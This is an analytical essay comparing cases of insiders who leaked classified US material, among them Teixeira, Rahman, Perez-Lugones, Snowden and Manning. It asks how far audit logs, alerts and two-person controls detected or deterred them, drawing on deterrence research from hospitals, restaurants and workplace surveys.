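Rahman clearly expected an investigation. He destroyed several devices and edited his journal to create a false account of his actions. He also deleted about 1.5 gigabytes of work data from his email and personal folder, The Hacker News (2025) reported. This might have hidden his motives, but it would not have changed an agency's central record of who had printed what. He pleaded guilty in January 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months that June.

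Schulte and Rahman worked for the CIA eight years apart. The agency took about a year to notice Schulte's theft and could estimate its size only to within a factor of 190. Rahman was found less than a month after his October leak, and court papers list how many documents he printed and when. Better monitoring may explain some of the improvement, but some must be due to the networks, because Rahman presumably used systems much closer to the CIA's main network, which was already better protected in Schulte's time than the one Schulte used.

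### Colleagues who noticed

Jack Teixeira was a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He maintained classified systems, including JWICS, and could read the intelligence on them although his job didn't require it. The FBI believed he began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022. Agents arrested him on 13 April 2023.

The people around him had noticed. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents:

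- In July or August 2022 someone saw Teixeira reading intelligence on Top Secret websites and told his supervisor, who didn't document it.
- On 15 September a colleague saw him writing on a sticky note while he looked at intelligence reports. Superiors told him to shred the note and stop taking notes, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he destroyed it.
- On 25 October, at an intelligence briefing, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with information he had no reason to know. Superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives".
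- On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again.

Three people knew they had a duty to report these incidents to security officials and deliberately did not. The inspector general found that members of the unit feared officials might "overreact". After the January incident, security officials did receive a heavily toned-down account, without the supervisors' memos. The inspector general concluded that a proper report would probably have led officials to restrict his access and could have shortened the leak by several months.

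The logs could have helped with this decision. Four days after the arrest, an FBI agent saw an audit of Teixeira's searches on a system used across the intelligence agencies, going back to 26 February 2022 (filing quoted by emptywheel, 2023). If his superiors had asked for the same audit when they learned of the sticky note, it could have covered more than six months of searches. Prosecutors later said that government records showed him starting to open "hundreds of classified documents" in February 2022 (Katersky, Mallin and Martinez, 2023, *Prosecutors allege Pentagon leak suspect Jack Teixeira accessed 'hundreds of classified documents'*). Teixeira was a technician with no need to read intelligence, so he would have had trouble explaining why he opened them.

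Emptywheel called the starting date of the audit the most alarming detail in the filings. The date is two days after Russia invaded Ukraine. If the system had not kept older records, investigators would know nothing about earlier searches. The date might instead be when he began searching, which would fit the prosecutors' account.

The logs seem to have played a supporting role in identifying Teixeira. Discord's billing records and interviews with other users helped lead the FBI to him (Associated Press via PBS, 2023). A government agency's logs then showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents about a day before another user reposted it, according to the affidavit quoted in emptywheel (2023). A second agency had a record of him searching classified systems for the word "leak" on 6 April, the day news of the leak broke. That search was a strong clue, but it came more than a year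 after his first posts.

Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people for "dereliction in the performance of duties", according to CBS News.

### An employee who worked on the monitoring

Nathan Laatsch knew more about monitoring than almost any other leaker. He was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), where his job was "enabling user monitoring on individuals with access to DIA systems". Those individuals included employees the agency was secretly investigating, according to *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made* (Anderson, 2025).

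In March 2025 Laatsch emailed an account he thought belonged to a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information. An FBI agent replied, JNS reported. In late April he began copying classified material by hand. Agents arrested him on 29 May after he made a delivery at an agreed spot, and he pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*.

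A tip in March led the FBI to open the case, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, so the FBI already knew about Laatsch when he started copying. This is the only one of the seven cases in which investigators clearly got ahead of the leak. They did so because of the email he sent, not because his own division had noticed anything unusual. The DIA's software may well have helped agents watch him afterward.

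### The 2026 cases

Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a 61-year-old contractor, was a system administrator with a Top Secret clearance. The FBI arrested him on 8 January 2026. Two weeks later, a federal grand jury indicted him on five counts of unlawfully transmitting national defence information and one of retaining it, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense Information Charges*. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The details that follow are allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

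Prosecutors allege that on 28 October 2025 Perez-Lugones printed part of a Top Secret report about a foreign country. Three days later, *The Washington Post* published an article that quoted the report directly. The original report ended with four bullet points, one of which was illegible in his printout. An FBI agent pointed out that the newspaper quoted the other three (Johnson (2026), in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*).

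This match is much more specific than the one in Winner's case, where six people had printed the report she leaked and the print records alone could not show which of them was the leaker. If the allegation is right, the missing bullet point links the article to one printout. Investigators could make the comparison because the contractor's system kept copies of the printed pages. Workplace printers usually record only details such as the file name, user and time, according to The Intercept's *FBI’s Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026).

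It is unclear whether the printer's log prompted the investigation or investigators consulted it only after reading the newspaper. The Intercept reported that the log led investigators to Perez-Lugones, and ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with clearances, credited his employer with detecting the activity. If they are right, this could be the first of these cases in which a log prompted the investigation. But neither account establishes that the employer noticed the activity before the first article came out on 31 October. The newspaper had published three of the five articles in the case by 12 December, when FBI agents began following him.

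Close surveillance did not stop the alleged leaks. Agents followed Perez-Lugones every day from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and from 17 December a camera covered his home around the clock. The fourth article appeared on 6 January, with figures from a report he had opened the day before, and the fifth on 9 January, the day after his arrest. Johnson wrote that agents had seen no meetings with the reporter and concluded that he had sent everything electronically. The agents may have chosen to gather more evidence before arresting him, so the dates don't prove that they couldn't have acted sooner.

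Prosecutors also quote a message in which Perez-Lugones told the reporter that he would go quiet for a while "just to see if anyone starts asking questions". If the message is genuine, he suspected that someone might review what he had done.

A newer case is at a much earlier stage. On 23 October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, and accused him of repeatedly opening classified reports outside his duties and sharing information with a journalist (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*, 2026). A judge rejected the government's request to keep him in jail before trial (Gosztola, *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail*, 2026). Somebody evidently compared what he opened with what his job required, and the important question is again whether they did so before or after the information reached the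 journalist.

### The seven older cases compared

| Person | What the records contained | What made someone look | First known copying to arrest | Amount taken | Did the person have monitoring in mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin, NSA contractor | Little made public | Messages to an outside company | About 20 years | About 50 terabytes, plus paper | No clear sign |
| Schulte, CIA | Traces on servers, but no user activity monitoring | WikiLeaks' announcement | 16 months, at first on other charges | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Yes; prosecutors said he deleted logs |
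| Winner, NSA contractor | Names of six people who printed the report | A reporter's enquiry | 25 days | One report | No clear sign |
| Teixeira, Air National Guard | His searches and some of the documents he opened | Documents spreading online | About 14 months | Hundreds of documents opened; he posted only some | He worried about colleagues seeing him |
| Rahman, CIA | Reportedly, downloads at his workstation | Documents on social media | Five to eight months | More than a dozen documents | Yes; he deleted files afterwards |
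| Laatsch, DIA | Not made public | His own offer, sent by email | About a month | Handwritten notes | Yes; he worked on it |
| Perez-Lugones, contractor (alleged) | Copies of the pages he printed | Possibly his employer, at an unknown date | 72 days | Material for at least five articles | Probably; he waited to see if anyone asked |

Six of the seven investigations began with a publication, a reporter's question or something the insider wrote to a stranger. The seventh may have begun with the logs. Once investigators had a reason to look, the logs often provided good evidence quickly. They were much more useful for identifying the leaker and establishing the extent of the leak than for catching someone in the act.

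The time between the first copying and the arrest seems to have fallen since 2016, but this is weak evidence that monitoring improved. Winner took one document and sent it to a news outlet at once, so investigators had a document to trace within weeks. Teixeira posted to a small online group for over a year before his documents spread more widely. In both cases, the time to arrest depended mostly on how soon the material surfaced.

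Counting from the first publication removes much of this effect. The FBI arrested Winner before her story appeared, Teixeira a week after news organisations reported his leak, and Rahman 25 days after his documents went online. Agents searched Schulte's home within days of WikiLeaks' announcement, although prosecutors needed over a year to charge him with the leak. In Perez-Lugones' case the wait was 69 days. By comparison, the State Department was still investigating the publication of the Reykjavik cable about three months later, when Lamo reported Manning. Investigators seem to have become faster at identifying a suspect after a document is published, though in Teixeira's case this was partly due to Discord's records.

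### Smaller leaks, and more paper

Martin and Schulte took terabytes or hundreds of gigabytes of data. Since then, the known leaks have involved one report, a dozen or so documents, or a few pages of notes. We would expect this if blocked disc drives and alerts on large transfers made bulk copying harder. Schulte's network had no effective controls on removable media, so his theft doesn't count against that explanation.

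The pattern has other possible explanations, though. Winner wanted to publish one report and Rahman's leak concerned one military operation, so neither had any obvious use for a million files. Martin seems to have been a hoarder, a type of offender that may be rare. With only seven cases, one more bulk theft would change the pattern.

Smaller leaks aren't necessarily less harmful. Rahman's two documents described an attack that hadn't yet happened, and The Dissenter noted that the government had repeatedly blamed him for a delay in Israel's strike. A limit on the amount of data leaving a network would not prevent a leak that small.

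Five of the seven insiders printed documents or copied them by hand at some point, and some of Martin's collection was on paper too. The timing fits with the idea that digital controls may have pushed people towards paper, but insiders have always used paper, and printing is the obvious choice for someone who wants only a few documents.

Two of the cases provide better evidence because in each one the leaker changed methods. Teixeira at first rewrote classified text and posted it as paragraphs. According to the Air Force Inspector General, he then began to worry about being caught transcribing at work, so he started taking documents home to photograph. Nobody at his base monitored print jobs, and members of the three-person night crew could be alone for hours. His fear of being seen led him to leak more convincing material, since the photographs showed the original documents with their markings.

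Perez-Lugones allegedly moved in the opposite direction, printing material in October, November and December and then taking handwritten notes on 6 and 7 January. His workplace kept copies of printed pages, so he may have begun to worry about the printer. But agents also found a classified report on paper in his car on 8 January, so he hadn't given up paper copies.

The two men's choices are consistent with people avoiding methods they believe others can see. It is therefore risky to judge a control only by activity on the channel it covers, because a fall in copying to discs might mean fewer leaks or a switch to printing.

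### The leaks nobody hears about

All of these cases became public because somebody published the material, reported the insider or brought charges, so they don't show how often monitoring stops insiders. Suppose that 20 employees try to take documents in one year. Monitoring catches 15, and their agencies quietly withdraw their clearances. Four others pass material to a foreign government undetected, and one goes to a newspaper. The public would see only the newspaper leak, although monitoring had stopped three-quarters of the attempts. The public would see the same thing if monitoring had caught nobody and the other 19 had spied undetected.

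The CIA task force acknowledged that if someone had stolen the Vault 7 data for a foreign state and never published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same would be true for the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. So the known cases probably overrepresent people who wanted publicity compared with those who wanted to stay hidden.

Court papers can omit alerts, because prosecutors include the evidence they need for a warrant or a conviction, and agencies have good reason to keep their alert rules out of open court. When an official document mentions only a "tip", an undisclosed alert may have played some part. The lack of public alerts in these cases is therefore limited evidence that none occurred. It is strongest for Schulte, because the CIA's own inquiry established that his network had no monitoring to produce one.

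A CIA programmers' network, an Air National Guard base and a contractor's secure office also had different software, staff and rules. Any difference between a case from 2016 and one from 2025 may therefore come from the workplaces rather than from nine years of reform.

In a few prosecuted cases, including Laatsch's, the government did stop an insider before anything reached a real recipient. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, wrote to a foreign government in 2020 offering to sell submarine secrets. That government gave his letter to the FBI, and agents posed as buyers until they arrested him in October 2021. Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA as an information security designer for less than a month in summer 2022. He then offered classified documents to someone he thought was a Russian agent but who worked for the FBI. Agents arrested him that September, and a judge later sentenced him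 to nearly 22 years.

Nine years after Snowden, the NSA's controls were at best partly successful in Dalke's case, because he had already left the agency when he sent the first excerpts. All three men were looking for a buyer or recipient, and each ended up dealing with the FBI. An insider who already had a trusted contact would not have given investigators that opportunity.

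## Does knowing that one is watched hold people back?

The known leak cases can't show how many people were deterred by monitoring. Better evidence comes from workplaces where misconduct is common enough to count. Researchers found that staff in a hospital and in several hundred restaurants broke the rules less once they learned they were being watched. Other experiments suggest the opposite, and all of this research concerns offences much smaller than leaking state secrets.

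### Likelihood, severity and speed

Deterrence theory, which dates from the eighteenth century, assumes that a person tempted to break a rule considers how likely, severe and swift the punishment would be. The person acts on their own estimate, even when it differs from the true odds.

Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on crime in *Deterrence* and concluded that the likelihood of being caught matters much more than the severity of the punishment. When young offenders in Florida turned 18 and faced harsher adult courts, their offending did not clearly fall. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. But when police in one experiment doubled their patrols in high-crime places, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

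Nagin notes that this evidence concerns the chance of being caught, not the chance of going to prison afterwards. People who are caught can lose their job, friends and reputation before any court sentences them, and he thinks these losses may far outweigh the official punishment. For the risk of being caught to deter people, some unpleasant consequence must still follow, though it need not be drastic. Researchers know less about how the speed of punishment affects deterrence. A review from NSI (2024), a US research company, ranks speed second, ahead of severity, but Nagin considers its effect unclear even in theory, because some people would rather get a punishment over with.

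Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, knew how severe the punishment could be, but presumably thought he wouldn't be caught. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes an FBI video of him in a rental car with a man who tucked a bundle of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen said he would go to jail if anyone found out, and then let the man copy out parts of a classified report.

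An official in 2009 could have believed that the computers logged everything and still reasonably thought that leaking to the press carried little risk. Herbig reports that between 2005 and 2009 the Justice Department received 153 referrals about leaks, opened 26 cases and identified 14 suspects. None of these cases led to an indictment, though some suspects may have lost their jobs or clearances. Prosecutors later became much more aggressive.

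Nagin also distinguishes between police catching offenders after a crime and police preventing some crimes by being visible. He thinks their visibility accounts for most of the deterrence, and he found little evidence that faster responses or better detective work add much. An audit log that investigators open only after a leak is closer to detective work, whereas a reviewer's phone call on the evening of an odd download is closer to a patrol.

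One of his examples suggests that even patrols have limits against insiders. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Street robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which often depends on misusing someone's trust, changed less.

### An email the same night

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports the hospital experiment, which tested something like that phone call. At a large academic medical centre, a monitoring system flagged staff for opening the records of patients they weren't treating. It flagged 444 people between January and July 2018. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night they were flagged, telling them that they had been identified as opening a record without a known work reason and that this violated the patient's privacy. It sent nothing to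 the other 225.

Four of the people who received the email (2 per cent) committed another violation by the end of July, compared with 90 of those who did not receive it (40 per cent). Those 90 people committed 326 further violations between them. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the emails worked without any visible punishment, although staff may well have expected some.

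The same system monitored the warned staff and the comparison group, yet two in five of the unwarned staff carried on. The existence of a log was not enough to stop them, and a prompt sign that somebody had read it made the difference.

The reported size of the effect warrants some caution. The paper's title calls the trial "nonrandomized", but according to the methods section, the hospital chose the warned staff at random. The description of the statistics includes a sentence about Medicaid costs that evidently belongs to another paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. None of this accounts for a gap between 2 and 40 per cent, but it would be good to see another hospital repeat the trial.

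Snooping is also very different from leaking. In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the first, which suggests curiosity about a particular person, perhaps a relative or colleague. Someone like that loses little by stopping. The warning also came after a first offence, too late to stop an insider who copies everything in one evening. And the trial included only people who had been flagged, so it would have missed anyone who planned to steal records and knew how to avoid being flagged.

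### Theft in restaurants

Restaurant staff who steal do it for money and usually know it is wrong. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 restaurants in five American chains. The restaurants installed software that checked till records for signs of theft, such as a server taking cash for a meal and then cancelling the sale. Each week it sent managers a report naming the servers involved.

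The supplier's installation team set up the software at different restaurants at different times, on a schedule that apparently had nothing to do with how much theft there was. So the researchers could compare the change at a restaurant that had just got the software with the change over the same weeks at restaurants still waiting for it. The supplier also ran the software on old till records, which let the researchers measure theft from before the managers could see it.

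Detectable theft fell by 22 per cent, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Total revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7 per cent. That is far more than the drop in detected theft, so either the staff had also been stealing in ways the software missed, or they worked harder for tips to replace the lost income, or both.

Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently. Few managers fired anyone, because replacing so many servers would have been expensive, and most either announced the software or let word of it spread. Servers with a record of detectable theft were also more likely to leave, apparently by choice. *Cleaning House* concludes, in the abstract of its published version, that misconduct depends on how managers run a workplace as well as on the honesty of the people in it.

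This is good evidence that monitoring can deter people who steal for gain, although more than three-quarters of the detectable theft continued. The effect was larger by the third month, at $48 a week, but the researchers could not observe every restaurant for that long. A partial reduction is useful to a restaurant but much less reassuring to an agency or company that fears a single catastrophic theft.

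Servers also face the same choice on every shift, and can adjust as they learn what the managers notice. An insider who leaks once can't learn this way, and may not be motivated by money.

### What people say they would do

Several researchers have surveyed computer users about misconduct more serious than they could safely provoke in an experiment. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, questioned 269 people at eight companies. Those who were more aware of computer monitoring, security policies and training were less inclined to misuse the systems. Unlike Nagin, D'Arcy and colleagues found that the expected severity of punishment mattered more than its likelihood. This may be because office workers can imagine losing their job more easily than they can estimate the odds of being caught, or because they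 answer a questionnaire differently from how they would act.

In *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett gave people short scenarios with varying details and asked whether they would break the access rules in each. People said they were much less likely to break them when the system could identify them, when they knew it kept a log and when they knew someone audited the log. These conditions closely match attribution, recording and review.

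*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey of staff at one Taiwanese medical centre, reports that the more computer monitoring staff perceived, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to follow the rules. Heavy monitoring may breed resentment, or the threat of punishment may add little for people who already feel watched. The respondents were a convenience sample, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

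All three studies measured what people said they intended to do. Few employees would tell a researcher that they planned to steal their employer's secrets, and those who would are probably not typical of the people who steal them.

### When monitoring backfires

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of agency*, argue that monitoring can increase rule-breaking. Their own summary, reposted in EQ Consultants' *monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, describes two studies. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. Because employers might simply monitor badly behaved staff more closely, the researchers then ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance,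 then gave the whole group a series of tasks and a chance to cheat. The half who expected surveillance cheated more.

Their explanation is that people who feel watched feel less in control and therefore less responsible for their own conduct, so they leave it to their employer to keep them honest.

The wider research gives weak support to the idea that knowing one is watched holds people back. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 samples and found a very small positive correlation (0.09) between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour at work. It accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation, and may partly reflect employers who install monitoring because they already have a problem. Still, if monitoring strongly deterred misconduct in general, the correlation should have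 been clearly negative.

The restaurant study may be compatible with this. Counterproductive behaviour includes working slowly and being rude to colleagues, which a program that reads till records can't detect. Monitoring could therefore reduce the misconduct it measures while making staff behave slightly worse in other ways. The restaurant managers also received reports that named staff, whereas people in a short experiment may see little reason to fear the consequences. If so, Thiel's result would apply to surveillance that feels intrusive but not very threatening, which probably describes much workplace monitoring.

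### From petty theft to rare leaks

No one has run a trial like the hospital's on leaks of classified documents, and it would be difficult because serious leaks are rare. If one cleared employee in 100,000 leaked something serious each year, an agency with 40,000 such employees would expect four leaks in a decade. If monitoring halved the rate, the agency would expect two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

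The alternative is to ask what kinds of people become insiders and whether the evidence from hospitals and restaurants applies to them. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon founded after the Walker spy ring, keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage and related offences. Herbig's report for the centre covers 209 people, 67 of whom began in 1990 or later. The table lists the main motives of those 67 alongside five kinds of insider. The last column is a judgement based on the studies above, not one of Herbig's findings.

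| Kind of insider | Nearest motive in Herbig's data | Share since 1990 | Would expecting to be caught hold them back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | None | Not counted | Probably; the hospital staff mostly stopped |
| Greedy | Money | 37% | Often, if they think detection is likely |
| Aggrieved | Disgruntlement | 15% | Uncertain; monitoring may add to the grievance |
| Ideological | Divided loyalties | 35% | Less, especially if they accept being punished |
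| Coerced | Coercion | 0% | Only if they fear it more than the person threatening them |

Most of the remaining offenders wanted to please somebody, a motive Herbig calls ingratiation. Money was the main motive for 63 per cent in the 1980s but has become less dominant since. Coercion was the main motive for 7 per cent of those who began before 1980 and for nobody since, though it appears twice as a lesser motive in the most recent group.

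These percentages are less reliable than they look. Two-thirds of the recent offenders had more than one motive, and Herbig acknowledges that choosing the main one from published sources was subjective. The database also includes people who broke export laws or stole trade secrets, some of whom never had a clearance. It contains only people who were caught, so if monitoring deters greedy people more than others, the database underrepresents them.

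Only seven of the 209 people in the data were prosecuted leakers, too few to give reliable percentages. Wilder (2017) notes in *Why Spy Now?*, an article in the CIA's journal, that most leakers receive no money. One of Herbig's seven, Shamai Leibowitz, was an FBI linguist who gave a blogger about 200 pages of transcripts from wiretaps on the Israeli embassy. He told the judge that he had let his "idealism and misguided patriotism" get ahead of him. The label "divided loyalties" fits poorly for someone who believed he was serving his own country. The threat of exposure also matters less to a person who, like Snowden, intends to be named.

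Wilder raises a more general problem for deterrence theory, which is that many insiders may not weigh the risks. She describes people with vulnerable personalities who, in a crisis such as bankruptcy, dismissal or a long-held grudge, lose their judgement and fixate on anything that might end it. Some immature people act on fantasies without considering the consequences. A warning banner that they click through every morning is unlikely to deter them at that point, although a manager who notices the crisis might.

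Even insiders who act for money tend to misjudge what they stand to gain. Of the offenders since 1990 whose payments are known, 68 per cent received nothing, in many cases because the authorities intercepted them first. That should discourage a rational thief, but only if the thief knows about it.

### The price of watching everyone

Monitoring affects all staff, most of whom would never leak anything. Siegel and colleagues found that it was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly higher stress, but had no measurable relationship with performance. Brink News reported that employees often say it erodes trust between them and their employer. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes research in which people considered a company with heavy monitoring less ethical and may have been less likely to accept a job there. The usual justifications for the monitoring did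 not improve their opinion of it.

Lost trust could weaken an intelligence agency's security, because employees who distrust the security office may keep quiet about what they notice, as some of Teixeira's colleagues did. Analysts may also share less. If reading outside their own subject can raise an alert, cautious analysts will stop doing it, even though the agencies opened up their networks after 2001 to encourage such reading. This harm is plausible, but none of the experiments measured it.

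Monitoring may also discourage lawful complaints. Software that records emails and keystrokes will record an employee writing to an inspector general about wrongdoing. President Obama's 2011 order on insider threats said that the programmes it created must not seek to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing, but this reassures only employees who believe it. Others may stay silent, or may decide that a journalist is safer than the official channel, in which case monitoring would have helped to cause a leak.

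Researchers who report these drawbacks generally think employers can reduce them. Thiel told Atlassian, a software company, that employees were less likely to feel that monitoring took away their control if managers had treated them well, and that people minded it less if they did not expect managers to use it to punish them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that staff had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive, but that monitoring of any form raised stress.

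Employers may struggle to make such assurances believable. In a 2021 survey that Atlassian cites, 88 per cent of employers who had started tracking productivity with software later dismissed workers because of what they found. A security team also can't promise never to punish anyone, because deterrence depends on consequences.

An agency can, however, respond differently to a first odd access than to a deliberate theft. The hospital's email named the problem and the rule, arrived the same night and carried no immediate penalty. An agency could send an analyst a similar note asking why she had opened an unusual file, and give her a fair chance to explain. An analyst with a good reason would find the reviewers reasonable, and the note would still warn anyone planning something worse that they were paying attention.

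## Would these controls have stopped Manning or Snowden?

In its 2016 review, the House Intelligence Committee concluded that "relatively simple changes" would have drastically cut the number of files Snowden could remove, or stopped him altogether. It gave three examples: installing software that automatically detects malicious use of download tools such as Wget, disabling removable media on the computers of staff who don't need it, and requiring two people for any transfer to removable media. The committee had good access to the NSA's technical papers, so its view deserves weight. But the claim that these changes would have reduced the number of files is much easier to defend than the claim that they would have stopped him.

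### Three simple changes

Software can easily detect that somebody is running Wget, but malicious use is harder to detect, and the NSA supplied the program to its administrators. A useful rule would have needed to compare what Snowden was copying with what his job required. He was supposed to move files between servers for staff in Hawaii, which did not explain why he was copying other agencies' web pages. A rule that flagged the copying of those pages might have caught him, if the reviewer had checked his explanation with someone else.

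The second change would have exempted anyone with a work reason to use removable media, and Snowden may have had one. The committee's footnotes cite an NSA paper called "Purpose of Functioning CD-ROM and USB Drive". Censors blacked out the passage it supports, but the title suggests that his machine had a working drive and that the NSA could explain why. If so, this control would not have restricted him in his first job in Hawaii, where he began removing files in summer 2012.

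Disabling removable media at Snowden's old desk would have mattered more from late March 2013, when he became an analyst and had to go back to that desk to take files out. It would probably have ended the removals about seven weeks before he left for Hong Kong, but by then he had already been taking files for months and had contacted two of the journalists.

Two-person transfer is the most promising of the three. Snowden removed so many files that he would presumably have needed a second person's help many times, and each time the second person could have asked what was on the disc or drive.

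The second person could also have approved the transfer without looking. Several colleagues trusted Snowden enough to give him their log-in credentials, and the one who asked about his overfull network drive seems to have accepted his answer. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Reuters that agencies presume people who have passed a security check and a polygraph to be trustworthy, WNYC reported. The second person would probably have been a colleague who made the same assumption. If the system had accepted a log-in as proof of a second person's presence, Snowden might have defeated the rule entirely with borrowed credentials. Requiring the second person to be there and inspect the files would probably have blocked most of the leak, while requiring only a signature would have slowed him down.

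Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology chief, was more confident. In September 2013 he said nobody could now do what Snowden had done, according to an NPR story carried by KPBS. The agency had moved its remaining USB ports into areas under two-person control, and he said administrators would not "do anything alone". Auditors later found that two-person access was still incomplete in 2016.

About a year after the leak, Anderson described the process in more detail to NPR reporter David Welna. An administrator would enter the room with one colleague, get the key to the equipment from another, and have to call someone else before changing the operating software. Involving several people makes it harder for an insider to rely on one friendly or careless colleague. But Anderson conceded that staff could not watch one another continuously, because that would "bring the agency to its knees".

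Bill Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, told Welna that the plan was "crazy" because people get tired and need breaks. In the early 1990s he had proposed software to monitor every keystroke, and he said the agency rejected it because analysts didn't want anyone watching them. He thought the software would have picked out Snowden "right away". Anderson replied that it would not have prevented the leak.

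Binney is right that people are poor at watching each other for hours. But Anderson has the better argument about Snowden, because a full record of Snowden's keystrokes would still have shown an administrator using administrative tools. Binney had also left the NSA more than a decade before the leak.

Anderson also said he was certain that nobody at the agency was trying to do what Snowden did. At the time, Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the NSA, was still taking classified material home, and continued for about two more years. Anderson was speaking only about people using Snowden's methods, which Martin may not have used. Even so, when an official says there is no other insider, it may only be that nobody has found one.

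### Would headquarters have noticed?

James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in February 2014 that officials would have detected Snowden's activity if he had worked at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, according to Fox News (2014). At the same hearing he said that no "mousetraps" could guarantee there would never be another Snowden.

The first claim has some support, since the Hawaii site had not yet installed the newer monitoring software. But Reuters described that software as designed to spot *unauthorised* people trying to open or download data, according to Dawn, and Snowden had permission to open much of what he copied. Officials told NPR that the documents he leaked were all on an internal file-sharing site that anyone with the right top-secret clearance could read, KPBS reported. Snowden's duties included moving especially sensitive documents from that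 site to a safer place, and one official said he "was observed, but it was his job."

Headquarters would therefore have seen an administrator moving documents he was supposed to move. For the same reason, the NSA's existing alerts for unusual traffic had not gone off. Better software might have raised an alert, but somebody would still have had to doubt his explanation, and the people who questioned him in Hawaii did not.

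Some of Snowden's other behaviour was harder to explain. In June 2012 he installed an update that crashed several servers. When a manager complained by email, he replied to everyone and copied in an executive several levels higher. He was reprimanded for it. The House Intelligence Committee reports that the mass downloads began about two weeks later. He went on to search the personal drives of people deciding whether to hire him, and later made the after-hours trips to his old desk.

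Monitoring that combined these events would have had a better chance of exposing Snowden than an alert based only on download volume. There is no evidence that headquarters was combining records this way in 2012, so Clapper's claim is possible but unproven. Clapper also had a reason to make it, because he had to explain why nobody had caught Snowden.

### One copier among 40,000 users

An invented example shows why a reviewer might accept an explanation like Snowden's. Suppose 40,000 people use a network and one of them is copying files in bulk. An alert has a 90 per cent chance of catching that person in any month and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other users.

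Each month it will flag about 200 innocent people (0.5 per cent of 39,999) and, on average, 0.9 copiers. Only about 1 in 220 alerts (0.9 out of 200.9) will therefore flag a copier.

If each alert takes an hour to check, reviewers need 200 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. They will also hear about 200 honest explanations for every dishonest one. On these figures, a reviewer who accepted every explanation would be right more than 99 per cent of the time and still miss the person who lied.

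A narrower rule helps a great deal. Suppose the system sends an alert only when somebody downloads files in bulk and then writes to removable media without a transfer request on file. This might flag 0.01 per cent of innocent users, or four people a month. It would also miss more copiers, so suppose it catches 60 per cent of them. The chance that an alert is real would then be 0.6 divided by 4.6, or about 1 in 8.

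With four alerts a month, reviewers can check each person's explanation against their work orders and with their supervisor. But the rule misses four copiers in ten. It also sends the alert later, when the files are already on a disc or drive, so someone has to respond before the copier goes home.

An organisation can instead apply the original alert to a smaller group. Suppose the copier is one of 400 administrators. Bulk transfers are part of their work, so the alert might flag 10 per cent of the innocent administrators each month, 20 times the rate for ordinary users. That is only 40 false alerts, and the chance that an alert is real rises to about 1 in 45. The NSA's alerts apparently treated large transfers by someone in Snowden's job as normal, which would have kept false alarms down but also meant that his transfers didn't trigger them.

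### Manning's discs

Manning explained how she removed the files in a statement to the court on 28 February 2013, when she pleaded guilty to some of the charges. *US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (O'Brien, 2013) is a full transcript. Manning said she first copied the war reports as a backup, because her unit's computers often crashed and SIPRNet was slow. She exported them in the background while she did other work, and each country's reports took about a week. She kept the labelled discs in the open, where other analysts could use them.

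On 8 January 2010, Manning put a disc of war reports in her pocket at the end of her shift. She copied the reports to her own laptop in her living quarters and returned the disc to the office at the start of her next shift.

Manning told the court that she had not intended to leak the reports when she copied them. There is some reason to doubt this, because the Intelink log shows searches for "WikiLeaks" from her workstation on 1 December, several weeks before the exports began. She said she had been curious about the group. Whether or not she already intended to leak the reports, a reviewer in early January would have heard about the backups and could have gone to see them.

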